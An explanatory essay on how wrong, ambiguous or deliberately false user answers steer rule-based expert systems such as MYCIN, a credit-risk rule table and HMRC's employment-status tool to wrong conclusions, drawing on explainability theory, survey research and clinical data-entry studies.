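# Steering an expert system to the wrong rules through its questions and answers

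## How an expert system turns answers into advice

An expert system is a program that gives advice or makes decisions in one field by applying stored expert knowledge to the facts of a case. Researchers built the early ones in university laboratories, and by the end of the 1980s companies were using them in everyday work. *Audit and Security Issues With Expert Systems* (O'Leary, 1992), a guide for American accountants, describes two examples. The bank Security Pacific used one to look for fraudulent use of debit cards at cash machines, and Northwest Airlines used another to check the prices of 50,000 to 60,000 tickets a night.

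An expert system has two parts that stay the same from case to case. The knowledge base holds general facts and rules, usually of the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion." The inference engine decides which rules apply and draws their conclusions. Because the engine contains no medicine or tax law, software firms could sell it in a package called a shell, which buyers filled with rules. The facts of each case have to come from outside. Some systems take them from a database, but many ask a user questions, and then the user's answers are the only information the program has about a particular patient or borrower.

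### A consultation with MYCIN

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and nearly 500 by 1978. William van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes parts of a consultation about a patient named Fred Braun. The doctor enters that Braun is a 55-year-old man and that a laboratory has grown an organism from his blood. MYCIN then asks which organism it is. The laboratory hasn't identified it yet, so the doctor types UNKNOWN, and MYCIN asks for preliminary findings. The organism is rod-shaped, and its Gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two broad groups, is negative.

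The doctor then answers dozens more questions, including whether the patient is burned or has a fever, and where the organism probably entered the body. For the entry site, the doctor answers "GI (6)", meaning the gut, with a confidence of six out of ten. At the end, MYCIN prints a diagnosis of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), a list of four candidate organisms headed by *E. coli*, and a prescription for 119 mg of gentamicin every eight hours for ten days.

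The six in brackets is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly a fact is believed or how strongly a rule supports its conclusion. MYCIN's scale runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), so the program stores the doctor's six as 0.6. It stores an answer with no number as 1. Edward Shortliffe describes this convention in *Details of the Consultation System*, and the on-screen instructions warned users about it. The convention saves typing, but it also means that MYCIN treats every answer without a number as certain, including those a tired doctor gave without much thought.

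### Backward and forward chaining

MYCIN chooses its questions by backward chaining. The engine starts from a possible conclusion and asks only for the facts needed to test it, rather than working through a master list of questions.

Every MYCIN consultation is an attempt to apply a single rule, RULE092. Roughly, the rule is that if some organism requires therapy, and the program has also considered organisms that no culture has revealed, then it should list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To test the first condition, the engine looks for rules that bear on whether an organism requires therapy. It finds RULE090, which concludes that an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease. The engine then looks for rules that bear on whether the disease is significant. One of them, RULE038, treats an organism as probably significant if it came from a part of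 the body that is normally sterile. No rule in the knowledge base can work out where the sample came from, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

Shortliffe describes two procedures, MONITOR and FINDOUT, that call each other to produce this behaviour. MONITOR goes through the conditions of a rule in order and calls FINDOUT whenever the facts for a condition are missing. FINDOUT gets them either from the doctor or from other rules, which it applies by calling MONITOR again. For laboratory results, it asks the doctor first and uses rules only if the doctor does not know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries the rules first.

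A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, so the engine stops checking a rule once it finds a false condition. If the site of the culture fails the test in MYCIN's RULE042, the program skips the rule's two remaining conditions and any chain of questions behind them, unless another rule needs the same facts. MIT's *Rule-based Systems Exercises* (2006), a problem set for students, gives another example in a toy investment adviser. The adviser's first rule about funds recommends none to a person with inadequate insurance. The program asks whether the user has health insurance (yes) and life insurance (yes). It does not find out whether the user *should* have life insurance, because the only rule that depends on this has already failed. It records the insurance as adequate and moves on to savings and investment goals. If the user had answered no to the first question, the program would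 have added "none" to its recommendations.

The conversation seems intelligent because each question has a reason behind it, which MYCIN would display on request. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a session about a real Stanford patient with meningitis, though MYCIN did not guide his treatment. Question 35 is whether he caught the infection in hospital. When the user types WHY, MYCIN replies with RULE545 and its six conditions. Five already hold: the infection is meningitis, it is bacterial, no organisms showed up on the stained sample, the patient has had no neurosurgery, and he is more than ten days old. The sixth is the one MYCIN is asking about. The user answers yes, and the rule adds support for *E. coli* and three other bacteria. MYCIN goes on to recommend ampicillin and gentamicin against four organisms. The laboratory had found none of them in this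 patient, and MYCIN's case for them came from applying rules to the user's answers.

Forward chaining works in the opposite direction, starting from the known facts and applying every rule whose conditions they meet. Each conclusion becomes a new fact, which may trigger further rules. According to *Impact of Conflict Set Resolution Strategies on Inference Efficiency in Rule-Based Systems* (Nowak-Brzezińska and Nowak, 2025), forward chaining suits programs that receive a steady flow of new data, while backward chaining suits diagnosis and troubleshooting, where only a few conclusions are of interest.

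An inference engine needs facts that match the conditions of its rules, but the facts don't have to be true. The researchers' experiments illustrate this, although their purpose was to measure speed. The researchers ran forward chaining on seven knowledge bases, ranging from just over 100 rules to about 150,000, and started each run with a randomly generated set of facts. When the set contained only 1% of all possible facts, the engine still reached a conclusion on the matter to be decided in 134 of 140 runs. At 5% and above, it did so every time. "Success" in their tables means only that the engine reached a conclusion.

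### Sound rules, wrong case

Two of MYCIN's rules show how a wrong answer can change its advice. Both apply to Gram-negative rods, like the organism in Fred Braun's blood. Under RULE036, growth without oxygen is evidence of strength 0.6 that the organism is *Bacteroides*. Under RULE037, growth with oxygen is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A further rule lists the drugs for *Bacteroides*, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at the top. The list does not include gentamicin, the drug MYCIN chose for Braun. So a doctor who enters "anaerobic" for an aerobic organism steers the program towards a different bacterium and different drugs, even though a specialist could inspect every rule involved and find nothing to correct.

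O'Leary, who taught accounting at the University of Southern California, was early to treat this as a security problem. In *Expert system security* (1990), he asked whether expert systems needed kinds of protection that other programs did not, and went through their distinctive parts, from certainty factors to the user interface. His 1992 report for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants listed "the solicitation of information that leads the system to use the wrong knowledge" among the things that need a control.

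"Wrong knowledge" here means rules that are sound but do not fit the case. O'Leary reasoned that most business programs of the time drew their data from databases, where the data had already passed many checks. An expert system often takes its data straight from a person, and people leave things out, misinterpret what they read and contradict themselves. If the data are incorrect, the engine searches the wrong part of the knowledge base. He proposed testing the answers as users enter them. He did not report a case of this failure or estimate how often it might happen, and he found very little earlier research on the security of expert systems. His argument rests on how the programs work, and it is hard to fault on that ground. MYCIN's two rules support it, since a single word makes the difference between them.

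O'Leary distinguished this risk from several others that also lead to bad advice or a damaged system. One is tampering, which means changing a rule or its weight. To reveal unauthorised changes, he suggested multiplying each weight by its rule number, or by some other number, and storing the products. Another is theft. A rival who learns a stock-trading program's buy and sell rules can trade against it, and someone who learns which transactions an audit program selects can avoid them. A third is that the rules were wrong from the start, because the expert was mistaken or someone sabotaged a loosely managed project. To find such errors, he suggested testing for circular or contradictory rules and comparing the system with the judgement of human experts.

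These protections do little against a false answer. The stored products still match because the weights haven't changed, and the rules can still be secret and correct. Theft of the rules is the one related attack that contributes directly to the problem, since a person who has the rules can choose answers to suit them.

### Who or what spoils the answer

Governments still use programs of this kind. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) classifies the platforms that determine eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California as hand-coded rule systems, with caseworkers often reviewing sample outputs before decisions become final. According to *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025), the Dutch tax administration has developed its own controlled language, RegelSpraak, for writing tax law as computational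 rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists other efforts to turn statutes into code in France, Denmark, New Zealand and Australia. Most of this work is still at the pilot stage and concentrated on prescriptive matters such as tax calculation and benefit eligibility.

One example is an online tool run by HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. It asks a worker or a hirer about a contract, including how the pay works and who decides what work is done, when and where. According to a government *Service standard live assessment report*, the tool compares the answers with a set of business rules and returns a decision on whether the work counts as employment or self-employment. A few answers can make a large financial difference. On its guidance page, *Check employment status for tax*, last updated in April 2025, HMRC promises to stand by the result as long as the information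 is accurate and in line with its guidance. Use of the tool has dropped by 73% since 2021–22, according to figures in Computer Weekly's *IR35* (the title is the common name for the tax rules on contractors), and about a fifth of users get no determination.

Users can give wrong answers by mistake. LITRG's *Are you completing the CEST tool correctly?* (2025), guidance from a British tax charity, warns that the result may be unreliable if users make assumptions that do not reflect their day-to-day working arrangements. Someone might answer from the written contract even though the job no longer matches it. Software catches only the most obvious errors. MYCIN corrected "MAEL" to "MALE", but it would have accepted "FEMALE" for the same patient.

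A careful and truthful person can still give the wrong value when a question is unclear. *Spot the Difference*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird on the 2025 revision of the HMRC tool, reports that users had found several of the tool's questions ambiguous or poorly explained. The problem was already known in O'Leary's day. *Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989), a review of a book on the risks of knowledge-based systems, repeats the book's warning that a term may mean one thing in the system and another to the user. The book listed this risk separately from false information and unreliable rules. In practice, it is hard to separate the effect of an unclear question from a user's honest mistake. A fair test is whether many users go wrong on the same question. If they do, it makes more sense to rewrite the question than to blame them.

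A self-interested user understands the question well enough and wants a particular result. HMRC's *Employment Status Manual* rules out reliance on results obtained through "contrived arrangements" designed to produce a given outcome, and it warns of financial penalties. This covers more than lying, because a firm could rearrange a contract so that each answer is literally true and HMRC would still refuse to honour the outcome.

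Finally, an outsider may mislead the user, who may then give the system wrong answers in good faith. An agency that wanted its contractors classed as self-employed, for example, could misinform them about what a question on control over their work means. In *Cognitive Hacking*, Cybenko, Giani and Thompson use the title term for attacks on computer systems that succeed by changing what users perceive and how they then behave.

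Input distortion is any difference between the true value of a fact and the value the user enters, whether deliberate or not. The motive matters to whoever has to prevent or punish the distortion, but the inference engine receives only the value. HMRC's tool is anonymous and keeps no permanent record of what people enter, so an official who doubted a result would have to check the contract and the workplace to find out which answer was false and why.

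## How a wrong answer changes which rules apply

Whatever the reason for a false answer, the harm it does depends on the rules that use it. A lie about income may get a bad borrower a loan, while the same borrower's lie about a university degree achieves nothing. Cai, Jiang and Mookerjee (2012), in *Designing Intelligent Expert Systems to Cope with Liars*, give a credit example small enough to check in full. Their aim is to adjust such a system for users who lie, but they start from rules that an expert would write for honest applicants. Six rules about four facts sort applicants into low, medium and high risk:

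| Rule | Income | Bachelor's degree | Employed | Past bankruptcy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | High | – | – | – | Low |
| R1 | Medium | Yes | Yes | – | Low |
| R2 | Medium | – | No | – | Medium |
| R3 | Medium | No | Yes | – | Medium |
| R4 | Low | – | – | Yes | High |
| R5 | Low | – | – | No | Medium |

A dash means the fact doesn't affect that rule. Income has three levels and the other facts are yes or no, so there are 24 possible sets of answers. Ten of them give low risk, ten give medium and four give high.

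Cai and colleagues turn the lender's rules into a decision tree, so that no applicant has to answer all four questions, as they might on a form. The tree starts with income. Applicants with a high income get no further questions, and those with a low income are asked only about bankruptcy. Those with a medium income are asked about employment and, if they have a job, whether they have a degree.

An applicant with a low income and a past bankruptcy is high risk under R4 if she answers honestly. If she denies the bankruptcy, R5 applies and she is medium risk. If she claims a high income, R0 makes her low risk and the consultation ends after one question, so she doesn't have to lie about the bankruptcy. Claiming a medium income would also let her avoid the bankruptcy question. She would then be low risk if she had a job and a degree, and medium risk otherwise.

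### When the questions stop early

Asking her all four questions would put more answers on file but would not change the result, because R0 applies to anyone with a high income, bankrupt or not. If she falsely denied a bankruptcy, the lender could compare her answer with her credit report, where a bankruptcy is quick and cheap to look up. After a one-question consultation, the lender has only her claim about income on file.

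MIT's problem set on the toy investment adviser shows how a designer can deliberately make a program stop asking questions early. In the basic version, the program keeps asking about savings and pensions even after it has concluded that an uninsured person should not invest. The exercise then changes the engine so that it stops trying rules about a fact that can have only one value once it has established that value with certainty. A user who says she has no health insurance now quickly gets the advice not to invest if the insurance rule comes first in the list. If that rule comes last, she gets the same advice after a long series of questions.

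The exercise warns rule writers to be very sure before they give a conclusion a certainty of 1, but users get no such warning, even though the program also treats their unqualified answers as certain. If a user misread the insurance question and typed "no", no later question would help her notice the mistake.

### Decisive answers

An answer is decisive if changing it alone would change the system's conclusion. If the facts of a case are *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ and the rules give the conclusion *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), then the answer *x*ᵢ is decisive if replacing it with some other permitted value, with everything else unchanged, gives a different *f*. The facts have to include those the program has not asked about. For example, when the bankrupt applicant changes her income from low to medium, the program also needs her employment status, which the definition keeps at its actual value.

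By this test, income is decisive in all 24 cases of the credit table. Bankruptcy is decisive in the eight cases with a low income. Employment and the degree are each decisive in four cases, all with a medium income. These are counts of possible cases, and a real lender's applicants would not be spread evenly over them. Even so, a lender who could verify only one answer would have good reason to choose income, if it were as easy to verify as the others.

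A false answer can also change which rule applies without changing the result. Suppose a man with a medium income has neither a job nor a degree. If he answers honestly, R2 applies and he is rated medium risk. If he claims to have a job but truthfully says he has no degree when the program asks, R3 applies and he is still medium risk. Falsely claiming only a degree would not help him either, because R2 applies to unemployed people with or without one. If he tells both lies, however, R1 applies and he is rated low risk. An auditor who tested the system by changing one answer at a time would not discover that the two lies together lower his risk rating.

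### Sufficient sets and overturning sets

A theorem from research on explaining machine-learning models covers such combinations, using two terms. A sufficient set is a group of answers that guarantees the conclusion whatever the other answers are, but would no longer do so if any one of them were removed. An overturning set is a group of answers that can produce a different conclusion if the user changes them and leaves the rest alone, where no smaller group within it would be enough.

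Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that, for any single case, the sufficient sets determine the overturning sets and vice versa. Each overturning set contains at least one answer from every sufficient set, and removing any answer would leave some sufficient set unrepresented. Sufficient sets relate to overturning sets in the same way. The theorem holds for any classifier that can be written in logic, including a table of rules.

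If a user leaves every answer in some sufficient set unchanged, that set still guarantees the old conclusion, so a successful change must alter at least one answer in every sufficient set. When the changes do this, the remaining answers cannot guarantee the old conclusion, so some choice of new values for the changed answers must lead to a different one.

For the bankrupt applicant, the only sufficient set for high risk is low income plus bankruptcy. Changing either answer overturns the result, so each is an overturning set by itself. The unemployed man has two sufficient sets for medium risk: medium income with no job, and medium income with no degree. Income is in both, so changing income alone can overturn the result. The other way to change an answer in both sets is to change employment and degree together, and those are the two lies that worked for him.

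It follows that an answer is decisive exactly when it belongs to every sufficient set. Some answers belong to none. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, includes the result that an answer appears in some sufficient set if and only if it appears in some overturning set. The bankrupt applicant's degree appears in neither kind of set, so the applicant never needs to lie about it to avoid being classed as high risk.

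The theorem is also useful for checking sufficient sets found by eye. The 2020 paper gives the example of a program that predicts whether someone will read an item or skip it. The program predicts "skip" for anything long, and for short follow-ups by unknown authors. For a short, new item by a known author it predicts "read", and the paper gives "short and new" as the only sufficient set. If that were right, changing "new" to "follow-up" would change the prediction, but the program still predicts "read" because the author is known. The paper therefore missed a second sufficient set, "short, by a known author".

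An earlier theorem does not depend on a particular case. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, considered all the minimal combinations of values that guarantee a conclusion, and all those that rule it out. They proved that every combination of the first kind contradicts every combination of the second kind on at least one fact. In the credit table, two combinations guarantee low risk:

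- high income
- medium income, a job and a degree

Three combinations rule it out:

- low income
- medium income and no job
- medium income and no degree

A dishonest applicant could use the list of combinations that guarantee low risk to choose which answers to give. A complete list of the reasons for refusal would be just as useful, because either list can be worked out from the other.

The new value of an answer can matter as much as which answer is changed. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva distinguish changes that allow a different result from changes that guarantee one. Changing his income answer may not help the unemployed man, because with a low income and no bankruptcy he would still be medium risk. Claiming a high income guarantees him low risk whatever else he enters, while claiming a job and a degree guarantees it only if he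 leaves his income at medium.

### The arithmetic of certainty factors

The credit rules either apply or do not. MYCIN's rules also have strengths, and its way of combining them became the standard treatment of uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Certainty Factor Model*. The calculation has three steps:

1. The engine takes the lowest certainty factor among the rule's conditions, since all of them have to hold.
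2. It multiplies that number by the rule's own factor.
3. If another rule has already given the same conclusion support *a*, and the new rule gives *b*, the total is *a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

The third step applies to evidence that points the same way. Each new piece closes part of the remaining gap to certainty, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the result.

Shortliffe works through the first step for an organism that is Gram-negative (1.0), probably a rod (0.8) and perhaps aerobic (0.6). Multiplying the lowest of these numbers, 0.6, by the rule's strength, 0.8, gives the Enterobacteriaceae support of 0.48. If the doctor overstated her confidence that the organism is a rod, the support would not change, because the lowest number would still be 0.6. If she instead raised her answer for aerobic to 1, the support would rise to 0.64. Raising both answers to 1 would bring it to 0.8.

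Suppose that a rule of strength 0.7 depends on one answer and that a second rule, which depends on other facts, gives the same conclusion a confidence of 0.4. If the user enters the answer without a number, the first rule contributes 0.7, and the total is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. If the user gives the same answer with a confidence of 0.3, the first rule contributes only 0.21, and the total is 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.79 = 0.526. The user's confidence changes the decision if the cut-off for accepting the conclusion is 0.6, but not if it is 0.5, because both totals are above 0.5.

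In its calculation, MYCIN treats a condition as false if its certainty factor is 0.2 or less, a threshold that Shortliffe says the designers chose empirically. Doctors entered their confidence as a whole number out of ten, so three was the lowest rating that counted. If the doctor in the example above had entered two out of ten, the first rule would not apply, leaving a total of 0.4.

The threshold can matter again further along a chain of rules. RULE036, which links growth without oxygen to *Bacteroides*, has a strength of 0.6. If the other conditions are certain and the doctor enters "anaerobic" at three out of ten, *Bacteroides* gets 0.18, and at four out of ten it gets 0.24. *UT Austin's Sensitivity Analysis*, a set of lecture notes, explains that MYCIN treats for every organism above 0.2. So if no other rule affects the value for *Bacteroides*, raising the answer from three to four adds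 it to the list of organisms to treat.

Such cases seem to be exceptions. The notes report that tests found MYCIN relatively insensitive to its certainty factors, partly because its low threshold makes it cautious. MIT's problem set mentions a study in which researchers rounded the rules' nine levels of certainty to just "possible" or "certain", and the system performed slightly better. Neither result covers false answers, which change the stored facts much more. MYCIN stores "no" as "yes" with a factor of −1, so a false "yes" moves the stored fact from one end of the scale to the other. A user will therefore usually do more damage by entering a wrong fact than by being too confident about a correct one.

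### Unknown answers and defaults

The credit table has no row for an applicant who does not know, or will not say, whether she has been bankrupt. If her income is low, neither R4 nor R5 applies. The designer has to decide whether the program should stop without a result or assume an answer. If it assumes no bankruptcy, a bankrupt applicant can get medium risk by typing "unknown", which works as well as lying and is much harder to punish. If it assumes a bankruptcy, it rates an honest person with poor records as high risk.

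In MYCIN, the engine usually skips a rule when the answer is "unknown". Some early rules had a second conclusion for when their conditions were known to be false, but an unknown answer did not trigger it. Shortliffe also describes how a doctor who is unsure can provide more information than "unknown" does. Asked whether an organism grows in clumps, chains or pairs, she can enter all three with different numbers, including a negative one for pairs.

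When a rule requires a known fact, answering "unknown" keeps it from applying, which helps the user if the rule refuses something and hurts the user if it grants something. The toy investment adviser has a rule against investing if the user's insurance is known to be inadequate. A user who answers "unknown" to every question about insurance avoids that rule, just as an adequately insured person does. In the credit table, R1 rates people with a medium income as low risk only if they are known to have a job and a degree, so an applicant who answers "unknown" about either cannot get a low risk rating from R1.

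*On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proves that the link between sufficient sets and overturning sets still holds when some answers are missing. If the applicant has a low income and it isn't known whether she has been bankrupt, she could be medium or high risk. Her low income is enough to rule out low risk, and it is the only answer she has given that she could change to get a low-risk rating.

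### One answer in several rules

MYCIN stores each answer and uses it again whenever another rule needs the same fact. Three rules, for example, use the answer to the question about fever. Rule writers generally put the most widely used facts first, because the system saves the most work when one of those conditions fails. A wrong answer to an early question can therefore affect many rules.

If a doctor types the name of a bacterium without a certainty number, for example, MYCIN records the identity as certain and sets every competing identity to −1. Shortliffe's RULE030 then looks up the name in a table and fills in the organism's Gram stain, shape and need for oxygen. RULE037 could have used those findings as evidence for a bacterial family, but it no longer applies because one of its conditions is that the identity is *not* known with certainty. If the doctor had typed the same name followed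 by an 8 in brackets, the competing identities would have stayed open and RULE030 would not have applied.

The program also counts a false answer more than once when several rules use it to support the same conclusion. If three rules of strength 0.5 all depend on that answer, the formula gives 0.5 after the first rule, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, as if the user had reported three separate findings.

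Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, explain that the calculation is wrong because the right strength for an uncertain rule usually depends on what else is known. Designers liked rules because they could add or delete one without rewriting the others. The text of the other rules does stay the same, and so does their meaning if they are certain. For example, "parallel lines do not intersect" stays true whatever else is in the knowledge base.

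They illustrate this with two urns. One holds one white ball and two black, and the other holds two white and one black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls without putting them back. If the first ball is black, the chance that this is the mostly black urn is two in three, and a second black ball makes it certain. If the first ball is white, the chance is one in three, and a black second ball raises it only to one in two. A black second ball should therefore get a different weight in each case, but a certainty factor has to be a single number.

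Heckerman and Horvitz proved that fixed numbers are correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Three rules that depend on the same answer badly violate this condition. Even separate findings tend to violate it when there are more than two competing hypotheses, and MYCIN chose among many bacteria.

In another of their examples, a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to tell him that his burglar alarm is ringing. Driving home, Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, and earthquakes have set off the alarm before. The news makes a burglary less likely, so the rule that infers a burglary from the alarm should become weaker. With certainty factors, the rule keeps its strength because earthquakes are not among its conditions.

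Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommend belief networks, which overcome many of these limits. A belief network records which facts depend on which and uses probability theory to work out the consequences. It would handle Holmes's true report of the earthquake correctly, but it would also respond to a false one. If Holmes wrongly told the program that there had been no earthquake, the network would raise the probability of a burglary. The certainty-factor rule would give the same support for a burglary as before, because it makes no use of his answer, true or false, and this limits the damage from a false one.

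## Questions that draw out wrong answers

People often give false answers without meaning to deceive, because of how a question is worded or which replies it allows. In the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, question 39 is whether the patient is a burn patient, but the rule behind it, RULE578, requires serious burns. If the rule applies, MYCIN adds evidence of strength 0.5 that *Pseudomonas* bacteria are among the possible causes of the patient's meningitis. In the recorded session, the user typed WHY, saw the rule and then answered yes. A doctor who had not seen the rule might also answer yes for a patient who had only scalded a hand, and MYCIN could not distinguish that patient from one with serious burns.

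### Words that can mean two things

Other MYCIN questions leave similar gaps. One is whether the patient has "recently" had headaches or dizziness, with no indication of how recently. Vague words do little harm when the facts of a case are clear. Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad measured what happens when the facts are unclear in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (1997). Professional interviewers phoned people and asked them questions from American government surveys about housing, jobs and purchases. The people answered for fictional characters, using written descriptions of their circumstances, so the researchers knew every correct answer.

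In one study of survey interviews, one of the questions was whether a character had bought any household furniture. This is easy to answer if she bought a table, but few people would guess that the official definition excludes lamps. When the circumstances clearly fitted the question, nearly all the answers were correct. When they did not, 28% were correct if the interviewers could only repeat the official wording, and 87% if they could explain what the words meant. An expert system that prints a fixed question is like an interviewer who can only repeat the wording.

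Hospital order forms have the same problem. Papanikolla, Bursua and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the accuracy of a mandatory indication field*, studied a form at a Chicago medical centre that required prescribers to give a reason for every outpatient antibiotic. They compared 350 entries with the notes from the same visits and found 92.5% accurate. In ten of the others, the prescriber typed the right reason under "other" even though the list had a suitable option. The remaining 16 were wrong, and in half of those the prescriber confused "genital tract infection" with "urinary tract infection". The hospital therefore replaced "genital tract infection" with "sexually transmitted infection", but the paper gives no follow-up count to show whether this helped.

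MYCIN's designers expected some confusion and gave users several ways to resolve it. Typing a question mark brought up a rephrased question with examples of valid answers, and typing two brought up a complete list of the answers the program would recognise. In an example from the on-screen instructions, the user types a question mark when asked about risk factors for tuberculosis, and MYCIN lists five, including close contact with someone who has the disease and scarring on a chest X-ray. A user who later realised she had misunderstood a question could correct her answer by typing CHANGE and the question's number. The instructions discouraged this because the program then had to reconsider the patient from the beginning, which could be slow.

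This help reaches only users who suspect they need it. Someone who thinks she knows what "burn patient" means has no reason to type a question mark. In the recorded session, the tuberculosis question itself lists all five risk factors, which makes it long and clumsy but ensures that every user sees the definition.

### Leading words and question order

A clear question can still push people towards one answer. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated about 40 miles an hour on average, and those who read that they "contacted" each other estimated about 32. In a second experiment, the researchers asked students a week after the film whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16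 of the 50 who had read "smashed" said they had, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit". An expert system for insurance claims that asked about "the crash" could get different facts from one that asked about "the incident".

Earlier questions can have a similar effect. In a 1948 American survey that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley describe in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion* (1950), just over a third of people said the United States should admit Communist newspaper reporters. When interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, the share rose to nearly three-quarters. People who had just said Russia should admit American reporters seem to have felt that fairness obliged them to give Communist reporters the same access.

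Survey designers can test different question orders and choose one. In a backward-chaining system, the order depends on which rule the engine is trying to apply, so two users may reach the same question by different routes. It is unclear how much this distorts their answers. The reporters question was about an opinion and the speed question about an estimate, and both are easier to sway than a date of birth or a laboratory result. The risk is probably greatest where the system asks for a judgement, such as whether an infection looks serious or who really controls a contractor's work.

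A warning attached to one of the possible answers might also put people off choosing it. Oertli, Staub and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders*, examined a required field at walk-in clinics in Tennessee. Next to "bronchitis", the form carried a warning that antibiotics are typically not indicated. For patients whose notes recorded bronchitis, the field matched the notes 88.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for diagnosis codes before the field was introduced. For most other illnesses, the field did better than the old codes. The researchers suggest that the warning may explain the bronchitis result, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.71).

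### When no answer fits

If a question offers no way to say "I don't know", many people who don't know will pick an answer anyway. George Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it. Far fewer did so when the interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion.

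If "don't know" is offered, people who know the answer may choose it to save effort. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, found that more people chose it late in a questionnaire and that offering it did not make the remaining answers more reliable. They were studying opinions, though, and an invented fact does more harm in an expert system than an invented opinion does in a survey, because the system's rules will act on it. MYCIN accepted UNKNOWN, and the user in the recorded session needed it for part of a blood count and for a question about neurological signs.

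Recent hospital data suggest how often people need an "unknown" option. In *Evaluation of antimicrobial orders with expanded indication for use*, Carlone, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026) studied a required field in antimicrobial orders at 17 hospitals and 21 emergency departments. Prescribers could not place an order without giving the source of the infection, and in about 10% of 46,035 orders they chose "source unknown". Without that option, they would have had to guess or type something into the free-text box.

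Longer lists of answers can make the answers less accurate. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, a systematic review, describes a study in which accuracy fell with each additional reason for prescribing on the list. In another study it describes, the odds that a reason was accurate were a quarter as high when prescribers chose it from a list as when they typed it in their own words. But rules need values they can match, so a person or program has to translate free text into those values, and a language model that does this can misunderstand the text.

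A preset answer may stay in place because nobody looks at it. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed to donate when the preset answer was no, and 82% when it was yes. That question was about a wish, and people may take more care over a fact. Still, a preset fact that a user leaves alone looks the same as one she has checked. Carlone and colleagues excluded orders made from standard templates because the templates had already selected the source of infection. MYCIN had the same kind of default, since it assumed full certainty when a doctor typed no number.

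Users who want to get on with their work may also fill required fields with false answers. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, interviewed 17 staff at a Dutch hospital about how they worked around its record system. A doctor described a pop-up about a patient's medication that had also appeared four weeks earlier. He could not prescribe anything until he entered new data, and in that situation, he said, "you are just going to make it up". A nurse said that when she emptied a catheter bag at 11 pm she recorded the time as 9.59 pm, because the system closed its day at 10 pm and a later entry would distort the figures.

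The nurse and the doctor both knew the entry was false, but neither was trying to obtain a treatment or payment that the rules would have refused. The nurse thought an hour's difference was negligible. The doctor was less comfortable and said invented entries could give a false sense of safety.

### Mistakes or gaming?

The interviews show that staff sometimes invent data, but not how often. To count false entries, researchers need a question whose true answer is on record somewhere else. A program at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston provided one. It advised emergency doctors who wanted to order a CT scan for a blood clot in the lungs, and Erik Ridley explains its rules in *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software*. The program first works out a risk score from the doctor's answers. If the risk is high, the order goes through. If it is low, the result depends on a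 D-dimer test, a blood test for clots:

- An elevated result lets the order proceed.
- A normal result brings up advice not to scan.
- If there is no result, the program recommends ordering the test or waiting for it.

Doctors ordering a scan had to type in the D-dimer result, although the laboratory's computer already held it. Gupta, Raja and Khorasani (2014), in *Examining clinical decision support integrity*, compared the doctors' entries with the laboratory's records for 1,296 patients and found that 1,175 entries (90.7%) were accurate. Of the 121 errors, 55 kept an alert from appearing, which is 4.2% of all orders. In 15 of these, the doctor entered an elevated result when the laboratory had already reported a normal one. In the other 40, the doctor said that nobody had ordered the test, although the laboratory had returned a normal result. Doctors later cancelled 21 of the 55 scans,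 and the other 34 showed no clot.

The errors that affected the alerts all favoured the doctor, and the other 66 made no difference to the doctor's progress through the program. This looks suspicious, but the alerts themselves could produce the same pattern from honest mistakes. A doctor who typed "normal" by mistake would see advice against the scan, look again and correct the entry, while one who typed "elevated" by mistake would see nothing unusual. "Not ordered" would also be an odd lie, since by Ridley's account it leads to a recommendation to order the test. In a busy emergency department, the doctor may not have known that a colleague had already ordered it.

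Gupta told Ridley that the study could not assess motives, so Ridley's headline overstates the result. The 4.2% is better read as an upper limit on deliberate false entries about this one test. It doesn't cover the risk score, which a doctor could inflate to avoid the D-dimer question. One item in the score is the doctor's opinion on whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis, which no laboratory can check.

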